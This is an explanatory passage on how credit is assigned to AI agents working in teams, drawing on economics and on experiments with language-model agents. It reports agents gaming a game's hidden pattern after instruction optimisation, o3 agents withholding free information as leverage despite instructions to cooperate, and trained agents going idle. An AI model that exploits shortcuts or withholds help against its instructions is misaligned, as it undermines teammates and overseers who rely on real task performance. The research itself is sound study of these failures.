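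Any balanced split that pays the first agent more than 8 and less than 10 would also work. A split of 9 and 3, for example, leaves each agent 1 ahead. But the designer has to know the costs to choose such a split, and one who mixed up the two agents would pay 3 to the agent that needs more than 8. Difference rewards get both agents to work without the designer knowing their costs.

An employer who wanted to recover the extra 12 through fixed fees would need the same knowledge. Fees of 3 and 9 would leave the agents with 9 and 3 when they succeed, but equal fees of 6 would leave the first agent 2 worse off than if it had never signed. Whoever collects the fees also gains 12 when the task fails, like any other budget breaker.

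In the second example, either agent can do the whole task alone at a cost of 4. The task is still worth 12, so the efficient plan is for one agent to work, leaving a surplus of 8. If both work, each receives 6 under the Shapley value, because each comes first in half of the possible orderings. An agent whose teammate is already working can gain 2 by joining in, so both work and the surplus falls to 4.

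Under difference rewards, the second agent to work would add nothing and receive nothing, so it stays idle while the other earns 12. The idle agent's efficient effort is zero, so it isn't being lazy. If both worked by mistake, the payments would total zero although the team had scored 12, so difference rewards can add up to less than the score as well as more.

The rewards don't determine which agent should work. Identical copies that see the same instructions and choose independently can't easily divide the roles. Each would end up working two thirds of the time, because at that rate the expected credit from working, 12 × 1/3, equals the cost of 4. Both would then stay idle one time in nine, and the average surplus would be 5.3 instead of 8. Giving the copies different instructions would let them learn different roles.

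The choice is harder when the money is limited. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) compares two payment rules for a platform that has a fixed budget and can see who contributes but not what contributing costs them. One rule pays each contributor a fraction of the budget equal to their marginal contribution divided by the total value. The other uses the contributor's Shapley value in place of the marginal contribution.

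If returns diminish, meaning that a newcomer adds less to a larger group, the agents' marginal contributions add up to no more than the total value they produce. Paying each agent its marginal contribution then never exceeds the budget. A task that needs both of two agents breaks this assumption. Each agent's marginal contribution is the task's full value, so the rule would pay out twice the budget.

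With diminishing returns, the marginal-contribution rule always has a stable outcome, in which nobody wants to join or leave. If no contributor's cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, every stable outcome achieves at least 47% of the best value the budget could buy. No fixed rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half. The Shapley rule can have no stable outcome, but Anagnostides and colleagues prove that it has a similar guarantee on average when contributors adjust by a common type of learning.

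### What an absent agent leaves behind

The Shapley value discouraged the first agent because the calculation treated an absent agent as one that does nothing. A designer who knows how often each agent works can define absence differently, and this restores the incentive.

Ben-Gal and Tong distinguish two ways to calculate an agent's contribution. One removes the agent, and the other, which they call retention, replaces its action with a new draw from its own policy. They proved that when agents act independently, every contribution calculated by retention pushes an agent, on average, in the direction that improves the team's score. This is also true of the Shapley value, which is an average of such contributions. With removal, they could guarantee it only for the contribution of an agent that joins last, which is the difference reward.

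Suppose each agent currently works 90% of the time on the task that needs both. Under the ordinary Shapley value, working raises the first agent's credit by 6 if the second agent works, or 5.4 on average, which is less than the first agent's effort cost of 8. Under retention, working raises the same agent's credit by 10.8 on average, the full amount it adds to the expected score.

The credits still add up, but to the score minus its average of 9.72. If both agents work, each receives 1.14. If only the second works, it receives 0.54 and the idle agent receives −10.26. Each agent's credit averages zero in the long run, so these numbers would make a strange wage. They are enough for a training update, which only requires knowing which of an agent's actions did better than its usual behaviour.

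Ben-Gal and Tong also proved that assigning each agent a fixed number cannot account for the score of every group unless the agents never affect one another's contributions. On the task that needs both agents, each scores 0 alone, but together they score 12. A ranking of agents by "value" therefore leaves out how much each agent's contribution depends on the others in its group.

### Subtracting what the agent cannot change

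A difference reward gives an agent the same incentive as the full team score, because the score with the default action doesn't depend on what the agent did. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, give this reason for the alignment, and they add that it is often unclear which default to choose. The choice changes the level of the credit but not the gap between actions. For a loader whose partner is working hard, the possibilities look like this:

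| What the designer subtracts from the team score | Credit for hard work | Credit for easing off | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (shared reward) | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| The score if he had eased off | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| The score if he had worked hard | 0 | −40 | 40 |
| The average score if he works hard 75% of the time | 10 | −30 | 40 |

Foerster and colleagues introduced COMA, which subtracts the average in the last row. Kuba and colleagues later analysed this average, called the counterfactual baseline. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. If a policy chooses action a with probability π(a), the average effect of a baseline b on the update is b × Σ π(a)∇log π(a), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. This equals b × ∇Σ π(a), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one.

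Subtraction does change how noisy an agent's credit is. Under a shared reward, a hard-working loader's credit drops from 100 to 60 when his partner eases off. Under a difference reward with easing off as the default, it drops only from 40 to 30. But on the task that needs both agents, the difference reward equals the team score, so it is just as noisy. Subtracting a default helps most when an agent's contribution depends little on what its teammates do.

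An experiment in Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* shows that noise can matter a lot when incentives are the same. Each of 100 agents decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, and the goal was for the chosen devices' errors to cancel out. All the agents used the same simple learning rule. Agents that received the team score had difficulty learning, and those whose reward subtracted an average over their own possible actions did best. With 1,000 agents, those using this reward beat a simple search by up to a factor of twenty. Agents whose reward subtracted one fixed default action did not make similar use of the extra devices.

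COMA was designed for the video game StarCraft, where each agent controls one fighting unit. The game could not be reset to replay a battle with one action changed, so Foerster and colleagues trained a critic, a network that predicts the team's future reward from the situation and everyone's actions. On four battle maps, COMA won an average of 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of games. A version with the same kind of critic but an ordinary baseline that ignored the teammates' actions won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%.

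An error in the baseline only adds noise, as long as the error doesn't depend on the agent's action. But COMA also uses the critic to estimate the score for the action the agent took. If the critic overrates an action, the agent learns to prefer it, just as an employee learns to please a biased supervisor.

COMA's baseline also differs from a fixed fee because it rises as the agent improves. A worker who expected better work this month to raise next month's standard might put in less effort. An ordinary training update treats the current baseline as constant, so it doesn't give the agent this incentive.

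Ben-Gal and Tong divide the noise in signals of this type into three parts: noise that no baseline can remove, noise from using a baseline other than the best one, and noise from errors in estimating the signal. An elaborate baseline can therefore do worse than a crude one if the designer has too little data to estimate it.

### Comparing a team with other attempts

GRPO, the group-relative method used in much of language model training, uses a baseline that takes less computation, the average reward of several attempts at the same task. This is relative performance evaluation, where the shared luck is the difficulty of the task. A team gets more credit for solving a hard problem than for solving one that every attempt solves. One attempt can't sabotage another, so the comparison avoids the problem it had with salespeople.

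The group's average includes the attempt itself, so the amount subtracted depends slightly on what the agents did. With 16 attempts, the result is 15/16 of what it would be if the attempt were compared with the average of the other 15. This does no harm, because it shrinks every incentive by the same proportion.

GRPO also divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards vary, which does change incentives across tasks. A successful attempt gets a signal of about 2.6 if it is the only success in a group of eight, but 1 if four of the eight succeed. The contract therefore rewards success more on tasks where success is rare.

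When the designer gives the group-relative result to every agent, as Avalon's training does, it is still a shared reward and doesn't distinguish one agent's contribution from another's. Comparing attempts at the same task removes the luck of drawing an easy task, but not the luck of having a good teammate in that attempt.

### Running the episode again

Designers of AI agents can often measure an agent's contribution by rerunning a task with that agent acting differently and comparing the results. Employers lack this method, since a foreman can't rerun a morning's work with one loader working harder. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that such comparisons require either running the task again or predicting what would have happened. Of the 69 papers it counts, only six concern teams of agents.

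Chen and colleagues developed a replay method called C3. It values one message at a time:

1. Run the team and record everything that each agent reads and writes.
2. Return to the point just before the message, and have the same agent write several alternatives.
3. Let the rest of the team finish the task from each alternative, several times if necessary, and average the scores.
4. Credit each alternative with its average score minus the average for the others.

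The last step is a comparison with peers that differ only in the message. The credit is exactly right on average if the record contains everything that affects what follows, or if the designer can redraw any missing random element. This guarantee fails when something relevant stays hidden, such as a change to a website since the first run.

In a team of two, one agent planned the solution to a mathematics problem and the other carried it out. C3 ranked alternative plans using four continuations of each, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 fresh continuations. Two rankings that each used 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the practical limit. The correlation for a critic trained on the same runs was only 0.29.

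The noise in C3's credit doesn't depend directly on the number of agents. If the score has variance σ² among continuations of the same message, then with n alternatives and c continuations of each, the credit has variance σ²n/(c(n − 1)). With four of each, that is a third of σ². But the differences C3 tries to detect can shrink in a longer chain. Chen and colleagues ranked the alternatives once with each half of the continuations. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 for the opening message of the two-agent team and 0.01 for that of a ten-agent chain.

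The opening agent in the long chain only restated the problem, so its alternative messages may have differed little in quality, and agents later in the chain might be easier to assess. Matching the reliability of the two-agent team would take roughly 200 continuations of each alternative instead of four, by the formula that Chen and colleagues use. Running that many would hardly be worthwhile, because the choice of opening message barely affected the result.

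The computation needed for replay grows with the number of messages the designer wants to value. Testing four alternatives at every step of a ten-message chain, with four continuations each, requires generating 760 messages, as many as in 76 ordinary runs. A two-message chain requires 24, as many as in 12 runs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists this growth as C3's limitation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, judged that such resampling would take too much computation during training, so they averaged estimates from similar steps in existing runs instead.

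Replay can still save computation in a small team, because it reuses the part of the run before the message. Chen and colleagues trained a two-agent team by trying two plans for each problem and four solutions for each plan. That takes 10 messages, whereas eight separate runs would take 16. In one comparison, C3 used 120 million training tokens, and a standard method with a critic used 192 million.

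C3 also trained better teams, but the size of its advantage depended on the limit on message length. When messages were limited to 512 tokens, the team trained with C3 solved 82.8% of problems on a mathematics test, against 74.5% for the better of two rival methods. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model solved 88.5% before any training and 89.5% after training with C3, while the same rival method peaked at 89.0% before its training broke down. Some of the large gain under the 512-token limit may therefore have come from learning to write shorter messages.

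A simpler form of replay removes an agent altogether. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained a "thinker" that writes reasoning and a "solver" that answers. The thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the solver's score when working alone, so the thinker gets nothing for reasoning that the solver didn't need. Removing the solver would leave no answer to grade, so its reward combines the results with and without the thinker.

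In one comparison, this way of assigning credit raised accuracy on the main mathematics test by 1 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward for all four models. Results on other tests were mixed, and one model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 45% on a set of competition problems. The method also used evaluations that the shared reward did not, so the gains don't show that it makes better use of the same computing power.

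Chen and colleagues object that deleting a message also changes what the later agents read. A solver used to receiving a plan may do badly without one, which makes even a mediocre plan look valuable. More runs don't remove this bias. It adds the same amount to the credit for every alternative message at that point, so it doesn't change which message gets the most credit, but it can distort a comparison between the thinker's credit and another agent's.

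Repeating a run exactly can be difficult even with a complete record of the text. Chen and colleagues cite work by Nils Matteson showing that feeding recorded text back into a model can give slightly different results from continuing the original computation, though the errors nearly average out. They also cite Ashritha Gonuguntla's finding that restoring the text doesn't restore the outside world. An agent can't unsend an email or reverse a database change by returning to an earlier message.

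A perfect replay measures what a message is worth to the team given how its members behave now. If a planner tries the new file format while the executor still expects the old one, replay will correctly show that the change lowered the score. This accurate credit keeps both agents on the old format, even though the team would do better if both switched.

### The contracts compared

The entries for shared and individual credit below assume that the designer measures the team score correctly.

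| Method | Share of its marginal contribution that an agent receives | Do payments add up to the team score? | What the designer must know | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | One nth in a team of n | Yes | The team score | Teammates' luck, as large relative to the incentive as under a shared reward |
| Shared reward | All | No, they total n times the score | The team score | Teammates' luck in full |
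| Difference reward | All | No, they can total more or less | The score with each agent's action replaced by a default | Low if agents' contributions are largely separate |
| Shapley value, with absent agents removed | An average over possible teams, which can be too little or too much | Yes | The score of every possible group | Low if exact, but estimates from a few groups add noise |
| COMA | All, if the critic is accurate | No, each agent's credit averages zero | Predicted scores for every action the agent could have taken | Removes much of teammates' luck but adds the critic's errors |
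| Group-relative reward, given to every agent | All, rescaled from task to task | No, they total zero across attempts | The scores of several attempts at the same task | Removes the task's difficulty but keeps teammates' luck |
| Replay of one message (C3) | All, compared with other messages the agent might have sent | No, each agent's credit averages zero | A complete record and the means to run the team again | Falls as the number of continuations rises |

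## Do AI agents free-ride in experiments?

An agent may fail to warn a teammate about a danger because it would lose more than it gains by doing so, which is an incentive failure. It may wrongly conclude that a warning would make no difference, which is a failure of inference. Or it may write a warning that the teammate can't use, which is a failure of competence. The team's score can be the same in all three cases, but Holmström's theory concerns only incentives.

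In many experiments, researchers describe the rewards in a model's instructions and observe how it plays. They don't train the model on those rewards, so the results show how it reacts to incentives it reads about. In other experiments, researchers train agents on the rewards, which can lead an agent to idle even if nothing in its instructions encourages idling.

### Paying to warn a teammate

Malenfant turned Holmström's model into a written game for language models, the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. In the basic version, each of two agents must choose from its own list of options. One list, for example, has options worth 13, 8, 6 and 2. The option worth 13 is unsafe, so the right choice is the one worth 8. The agent choosing from that list can't find out by itself which option is unsafe, but its teammate can.

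1. Each agent either answers an easy question for a reward of 0.35 or pays 0.10 to learn which option on its teammate's list is unsafe.
2. An agent that paid for a check can post a warning.
3. Each agent reads the warnings and chooses an option. An agent that picks the best safe option earns 0.15, and each agent earns a further 0.50 if both choose correctly.

If agents always choose correctly after a warning and wrongly without one, an agent's total reward is as follows.

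| | Teammate checks | Teammate answers the question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checks | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent answers the question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both agents checking is a Nash equilibrium, and so is neither checking. Checking costs an agent 0.45, counting the fee and the lost reward, and can earn it 0.50, so a selfish agent should check only if its teammate is more than 90% likely to check too.

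To remove this uncertainty, Malenfant scripted a teammate that always checks, and varied how much of the reward for team success went to the model. Team success is worth 1.00 to the pair, so a model with a share of α gains α from a check and gives up 0.35 plus the fee, k. It should check only if α is greater than 0.35 + k. With a fee of 0.10, the threshold is 45%. Below that, a check still benefits the pair, but the model loses by making it. Holmström's partners make the same comparison when they weigh their effort against their own share of what it produces.

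Each model made 3,015 decisions, at nine different fees. Three models switched very close to the predicted share.

| Model | Average error in the switching share | Checks when it would lose 0.05 | Checks when it would gain 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.013 | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0.024 | 0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% |

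Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Fable 5 had no switching share because they checked more than half the time even when their share was small. Fable checked in 97.9% of the decisions in which checking would lower its own reward, and Opus did so in 46.3%. Both models understood the payoffs and correctly answered every test question about them. In some of their written explanations, they accepted the lower reward and prioritized keeping the teammate away from the unsafe option.

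Opus's small average error is a little misleading. It checked in only 14.8% of cases when it stood to lose 0.05, so it must have helped much more often in its other loss-making decisions, which a selfish agent has no reason to do.

An agent in this game can help at a private loss without being extremely generous. If it valued its teammate's reward at just over 45% of its own, it would pay the 0.10 fee even with a share of zero. Sol and Nemotron followed their assigned reward more closely, so they helped less when their share was small.

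### When help is useful only if everyone helps

Models behaved differently when the teammate was not a script. At a fee above 0.15, a selfish agent should answer its own question even if certain that its teammate will check. The pair does better if both check, as long as the fee is below 0.30. Sol checked in 98.9% of cases at a fee of 0.15, about 80% at 0.25, 70% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40. Its choices matched the pair's interest more closely than they matched the equilibrium prediction, as they might if it expected its teammate to make the same choice.

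Fable had nearly always helped the scripted teammate, but it checked in only 26.7% of cases at a fee of 0.10, and its teams never succeeded. Doubt about the teammate might explain the difference. A single game is a poor basis for judging whether a model is generous or selfish.

Malenfant also tried larger teams, in which every agent checks one teammate's list and the team succeeds only if all choose correctly. Each agent still receives 0.50 for success, so adding agents doesn't dilute the reward. But a selfish agent benefits from checking only if it can count on all its teammates to check too. In a team of ten, the chance that all nine others check must be at least 90%, so each must be at least 98.8% likely to check.

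Opus checked 90% of the time in teams of two and 14.7% of the time in teams of ten, where it usually took the safe 0.35 instead. This resembles how the New York students stopped working under the group bonus once they doubted that the group would reach its target.

Sol still checked in 96% of cases in teams of ten, and those teams succeeded 68.9% of the time. If ten agents each checked independently 96% of the time, all ten would check in 66.5% of games, so occasional slips are enough to explain the failures. A selfish agent would not have kept checking, because the chance that all nine teammates check is about 69%, which makes a check worth 0.35 to an agent that gives up 0.45 by checking.

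Other teams failed because of poor execution. Muse's answers often broke the game's format, and in teams of ten only 12.7% of its agents followed the format throughout. The small model Gemma-2-2B would look like an excellent teammate if only checks were counted, since it checked in 77.8% of cases, but only 9.2% of its opportunities to help ended with a correct warning and a correct choice.

### A shortcut that made checking unnecessary

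Malenfant then tried to improve the teams with GEPA, a method that rewrites a model's instructions without changing its weights. The model reviews its scored attempts and proposes new instructions, and GEPA keeps the versions that score better. Muse's team success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its checking rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

Muse had found that the unsafe option in the game always had the highest value, so an agent could avoid it by choosing the second-highest. If both agents use this rule and answer their own questions correctly, each earns 1.00, compared with 0.55 if both pay for checks. The agents could already predict the result of a check, so by Holmström's rule about informative signals, they were right to stop paying for it.

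Malenfant tested whether the new instructions depended on the pattern by changing the pattern and keeping the instructions the same. When the unsafe option no longer had any particular rank, Muse's team success rate fell to 12.5%. When the lowest-valued option was unsafe, it fell to zero, because following the rule now meant avoiding the correct option. The games had not become too hard, since Muse with its original instructions succeeded in 89.1% of the first set and 100% of the second.

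Opus reached 100% in the original game with three separately optimised sets of instructions. With the set that required it to check every time, Opus continued to succeed after the pattern changed. With the other two, it used the shortcut and failed as Muse did. A designer looking only at the original score would have had no reason to prefer the reliable set.

Malenfant's response is a method called CREDIT, which rewards a check for the difference it makes.

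1. For each game that the agents can see, CREDIT creates four hidden versions. They look identical, but different options are unsafe. No rule based on appearance can be right in all four.
2. It plays each version with an agent checking, then replays it with that agent answering its own question, and compares the team's scores.
3. A check earns credit only if the agent checks in all four versions and the check raises the score in each. The credit is the smallest of the four gains.
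4. CREDIT first improves the instructions for checking, writing warnings and using warnings separately, then tests them together.

The replay is a kind of difference reward that uses the worst case instead of the average. With CREDIT's instructions, Muse and Opus checked every time and succeeded in every test game, whichever option was unsafe. Smaller models improved less. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo checked 99% of the time, but its teams succeeded in only 42.2% of the original games because agents still wrote poor warnings or ignored good ones.

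The credit calculation may not fully explain these results. If both agents check, the team scores 0.55. If one agent answers its question instead, the score falls to 0.20 when its uninformed teammate chooses wrongly, but rises to 0.775 when the teammate happens to choose correctly. In the second case, checking lowers the score by 0.225, so it earns no credit. This happened in the final stage for all three of Opus's sets of instructions. They passed because CREDIT's selection score also rewards valid answers, checking and correct use of warnings. Opus had also checked in 90% of cases before any optimisation.

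When the lowest-valued option was unsafe, Opus's agents would have chosen correctly without a warning, but they still paid for every check. CREDIT in effect protects against a change in this pattern, which is worthwhile only if the pattern may change.

### An agent that training made idle

Zhang and colleagues studied two agents that take turns working on a mathematics problem. One plans how to solve it and the other carries out the reasoning. Both run on the same weights. Under the existing training method, ReMA, both learn from whether the final answer is correct. Neither agent loses anything by working, so neither has an economic reason to shirk.

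The reasoning agent nevertheless became idle. It often sent blank messages or copied the plan, while the planner did nearly all the work. To measure an agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues hid its message from the model and recorded how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. The reasoning agent's influence fell towards zero as training continued.

They trace the problem to a term meant to stop long conversations from dominating training. The term divides each turn's contribution to the update, Z, by the number of turns in the run, T, so the contribution becomes g = Z/T.

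Their theorem compares a short run of T_S turns with a longer run of T_L turns that begins the same way and earns the same final reward. Z is the original contribution of an early decision the runs share, g is its effect on training, and the bars denote size. If ‖Z_L‖/‖Z_S‖ is less than T_L/T_S, then ‖g_S‖ is greater than ‖g_L‖. The decision therefore has more effect on training in the short run unless its original contribution was larger in the longer run by at least the ratio T_L/T_S.

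Suppose the pair can solve a problem in two turns if the reasoning agent copies the plan, or in four if it examines the plan first. Both runs succeed, and each turn starts with the same contribution. Dividing by the number of turns leaves half of that contribution in the two-turn run and a quarter in the four-turn run. Each extra turn therefore weakens the reinforcement for a success, much as extra effort reduces a worker's net gain from succeeding. Nobody wrote this penalty into the reward, and the agents don't experience it as fatigue.

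The comparison with an effort cost holds only for successful runs. The inequality in Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that training penalises a short failure more than a long one, because the short run has the larger update, although they say the opposite. Once training subtracts the group's average reward, successes favour short runs and failures favour long ones. If two-turn and four-turn runs succeeded equally often, these effects would cancel on average. The theorem identifies a distortion that could favour idleness, but it does not prove that the distortion caused the idleness observed.

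The experiments provide better evidence. Early in training, runs with an idle agent did have fewer turns. Zhang and colleagues' method, Dr. MAMR, removes the division, rewards messages that influence later ones, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. The scores below are for a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems.

| Version | Problems solved |
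|---|---|
| Pair before training | 75.0% |
| Pair after ReMA training | 74.4% |
| Pair after ReMA training, with instructions to avoid trivial replies | 75.6% |
| Single agent trained alone | 75.5% |
| Pair trained with Dr. MAMR | 78.6% |

The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is only three problems, so it is weak evidence by itself. Across seven tests, however, the ReMA pair averaged 52.0%, compared with 55.1% for the single agent and 58.4% for the Dr. MAMR pair. Restoring the division to Dr. MAMR lowered its score on a set of olympiad problems from 52.3% to 47.9%. Removing the reward for influence lowered it to 45.3%, so the division was only part of the problem.

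Rewarding influence has its own risk, because a misleading message can change what follows as much as a helpful one. The shared reward may also have contributed to the idleness, because it reinforces a blank reply whenever the planner solves the problem anyway.

### When one agent works and the other waits

An agent that receives the full team reward minus its own cost can still end up idle if its teammate will do the work. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, give an example in which two agents each earn 1 if at least one of them works, and working costs 0.4. If one works and the other stays idle, the worker gains 0.6, the idle agent gains 1, and neither can do better by changing its own action.

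Qu and colleagues call this free-riding because they define the term as a difference in the costs agents bear. But it is also an efficient division of labour, as in the earlier task that either agent could do alone. It becomes a problem when the agents meet new partners, because two agents that have both learned to wait will earn nothing together.

AI agents learned to free-ride in a simplified kitchen game based on Overcooked. The two agents share 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot, but each loses 0.2 points for every move it makes and 2 for a collision. With standard training, one agent always learned to stay still while the other cooked. Pairs of idle agents from different training runs did badly.

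The proposed remedy is strategic risk aversion, which means preparing for a partner that may behave worse than expected. During training, each agent plays against an imaginary partner that tries to lower the agent's reward but is penalized for straying too far from the real partner's behavior. Raising a parameter, τ, makes the agent more cautious by reducing this penalty, which lets the imaginary partner behave worse.

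In the two-agent example, suppose the partner works 95% of the time. Waiting then earns 0.95 on average, while working always earns 0.6. Under the paper's formula, an agent with a τ of 1 values waiting at 0.92, so it waits. An agent with a τ of 10 values waiting at only 0.30, so it works. A higher τ makes waiting less attractive because the waiting agent has the most to lose if its partner stops working.

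Qu and colleagues proved that, in symmetric two-agent games with a finite number of actions, the cost difference in any equilibrium is at most δ if the agents' level of caution, τ, exceeds C/δ². The constant C depends on the game and on how randomly the agents act. Halving δ therefore quadruples the required level of caution. In the kitchen game, the agents stopped idling as τ rose, and they earned more both with their training partners and with new ones.

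They also proved that caution raises the shared reward in a class of games with smooth costs. In one example, two robots push an object towards a target 1 metre away. Each robot loses reward equal to half the square of its own force plus half the square of the remaining distance. Ordinary selfish robots each push with a force of one third, which leaves the object a third of a metre short, while more cautious robots push harder.

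Whether the harder push is an improvement depends on how the designer counts the result. If reaching the target benefits each robot separately, a force of 0.4 each is best, and moderate caution achieves it. If the designer counts the object's position only once, a force of one third each was already best. This fits the earlier calculation, where agents that received the full score minus their own costs worked efficiently without further correction.

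Caution can also lower performance. In Tag, a game in which two chasers pursue a runner, cautious agents did slightly worse with their training partners but much better with unfamiliar ones. In another test, pairs of language models debated school mathematics problems, and a problem counted as solved only if both gave the right answer. Cautious training raised the success rate of one mismatched pair from 71.1% to 84.8%, though other pairs gained much less. The training helped there by making models more resistant to a partner's mistakes, since the debate had no evident reward for leaving the work to someone else.

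### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

In a public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, put seven copies of a language model through 15 rounds of such a game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally, so in a group of seven, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. Agents could choose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not.

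The instructions explained the rules to the agents but didn't give them a goal. In the table, free-riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7.2% |
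| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% |

The o1 and o3-mini models, which reason at length before answering, contributed less than the others. Economic theory predicts that a selfish player will contribute nothing in a group without punishments, and o1-mini came closest to this. But the models also differ in training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. When o3-mini reasoned more, it contributed more on average, though high reasoning also produced the most free-riders.

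*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) made a broader comparison and did not find the same pattern. It tested 41 models with downloadable weights in six games, including one partly inspired by Holmström's model. On a scale from 0 for the best group outcome to 1 for the selfish equilibrium, reasoning versions were on average 0.02 further from the best group outcome than non-reasoning versions. The uncertainty range ran from 0.07 closer to 0.11 further away, so the study found no clear difference but can't rule out a modest one.

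The choice of game affected the results far more than reasoning did. Models came close to the best group outcome 64% of the time in a game where everyone's payoff depended on the lowest effort by any player, but only 2.4% of the time in a public goods game. Kumar and colleagues also found that behaviour in the games helped predict how well teams of the same models wrote scientific reports under a shared budget, after controlling for other differences. The games therefore seem to measure something relevant to teamwork, although a single game can't measure all of it.

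*Everyone Contributes!* uses a public goods game to design a reward instead of a test. Its method, MAC-SPGG, has several language models work in sequence, each reading earlier answers before writing its own. Agent i receives

Rᵢ = −ℓᵢ + (ρ/n)C − P × [C < B] + γcᵢC/B.

Here ℓᵢ is the agent's cost, C is the quality of the last agent's answer, and n is the number of agents. Each agent receives a share of the result, which the designer multiplies by ρ. If quality falls below a target B, every agent incurs a penalty P. The final term is a bonus that depends on both the quality of the agent's own work, cᵢ, and the team's result.

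The paper proves that, under certain conditions, all agents contribute in the only equilibrium. One condition is that ρ/n exceeds every agent's cost of adding another unit of quality, even at the highest quality. An agent whose work raises the final score one for one would then gain by contributing even without the bonus, so the condition excludes much of the free-riding problem by assumption. A partnership could not afford to motivate every member this way, but a designer can because training rewards need no funding.

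In tests with three copies of the model Qwen3-8B that each saw only the previous answer, the method raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 77% to 94%. The tests only compared results with and without the whole method, so they don't show whether the bonus caused the improvement. A single copy given a few worked examples scored 92%, which suggests that passing answers along without the method lowered accuracy.

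Competence also had a large effect. In a team of three different models, accuracy on the same problems ranged from 66% to 95% depending on the order in which they worked. Accuracy was lowest when the smallest model wrote the final answer, and a stronger incentive can't make up for that model's lack of knowledge.

### Failing to help when help is free

If a private cost were the only obstacle to cooperation, agents should cooperate when helping is free and they have instructions to help. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* with teams of ten copies of the same model. Each agent had tasks that required information held by others. Sending information cost nothing, and the sender kept a copy. All agents had instructions to cooperate and maximise the team's total revenue, but only the agent that completed a task received its revenue.

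A simple program that requested and sent everything completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 161, OpenAI's o3-mini completed 103, and the more capable o3 completed only 34, or 17% of the program's total. General ability did not predict performance across the eight models, though the sample is small and all the models date from 2025.

To find out why teams failed, Yadav and colleagues automated part of the work. In one version, the system made every request, so agents mainly had to decide whether to answer. In another, it answered every request, so agents only had to ask for information and submit their tasks. Scores are percentages of the simple program's score.

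| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

The o3 agents could do the tasks but did not send enough information. About 39% of their recorded thoughts mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, as if they were in a market. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered requests well but was poor at making them or finishing its tasks. GPT-4.1-mini struggled both to share information and to do its tasks.

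The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It answered 94.6% of requests without automation, but its score fell by two thirds when the system made the requests automatically. Automatic requests should have made the job easier for a willing agent, but they may also have changed how the agents behaved. A low score in that version therefore doesn't necessarily indicate unwillingness in the original game.

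Yadav and colleagues also tried small changes to the original game. Paying agents a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece of information they sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about 100 tasks. Explicit instructions to request, send and submit raised o3's output by 83% without changing any payoff. Hiding other agents' earnings and some records helped several models but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%.

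### Which failures does the economics explain?

Holmström's model best explains a failure when helping has a private cost and the agent stops helping because its share of the benefit is too small. The experiments fit this description to different degrees.

| What happened | Main kind of failure | What the economics explains |
|---|---|---|
| Sol and Nemotron stopped checking below a certain share | Incentive | Why they stopped, and at what share |
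| Opus stopped checking in large teams | Incentive, combined with doubt about teammates | Why a group reward can collapse, though each agent's reward for success did not shrink |
| Muse learned a shortcut that later failed | Inference | Why redundant information isn't worth buying, but not why the agents relied on a temporary pattern |
| The reasoning agent became idle under ReMA | Inference, by the training method | Only a comparison between extra turns and costly effort |
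| One kitchen agent stayed still | Incentive | Why an agent avoids costly moves when its partner will do the work |
| o1-mini kept most of its tokens | Incentive | Why a selfish player contributes little |
| o3 withheld free information | Probably inference, about what kind of game it was playing | Why a small bonus could help, but not why it withheld |
| GPT-4.1-mini neither shared nor finished tasks reliably | Mostly competence | Very little |

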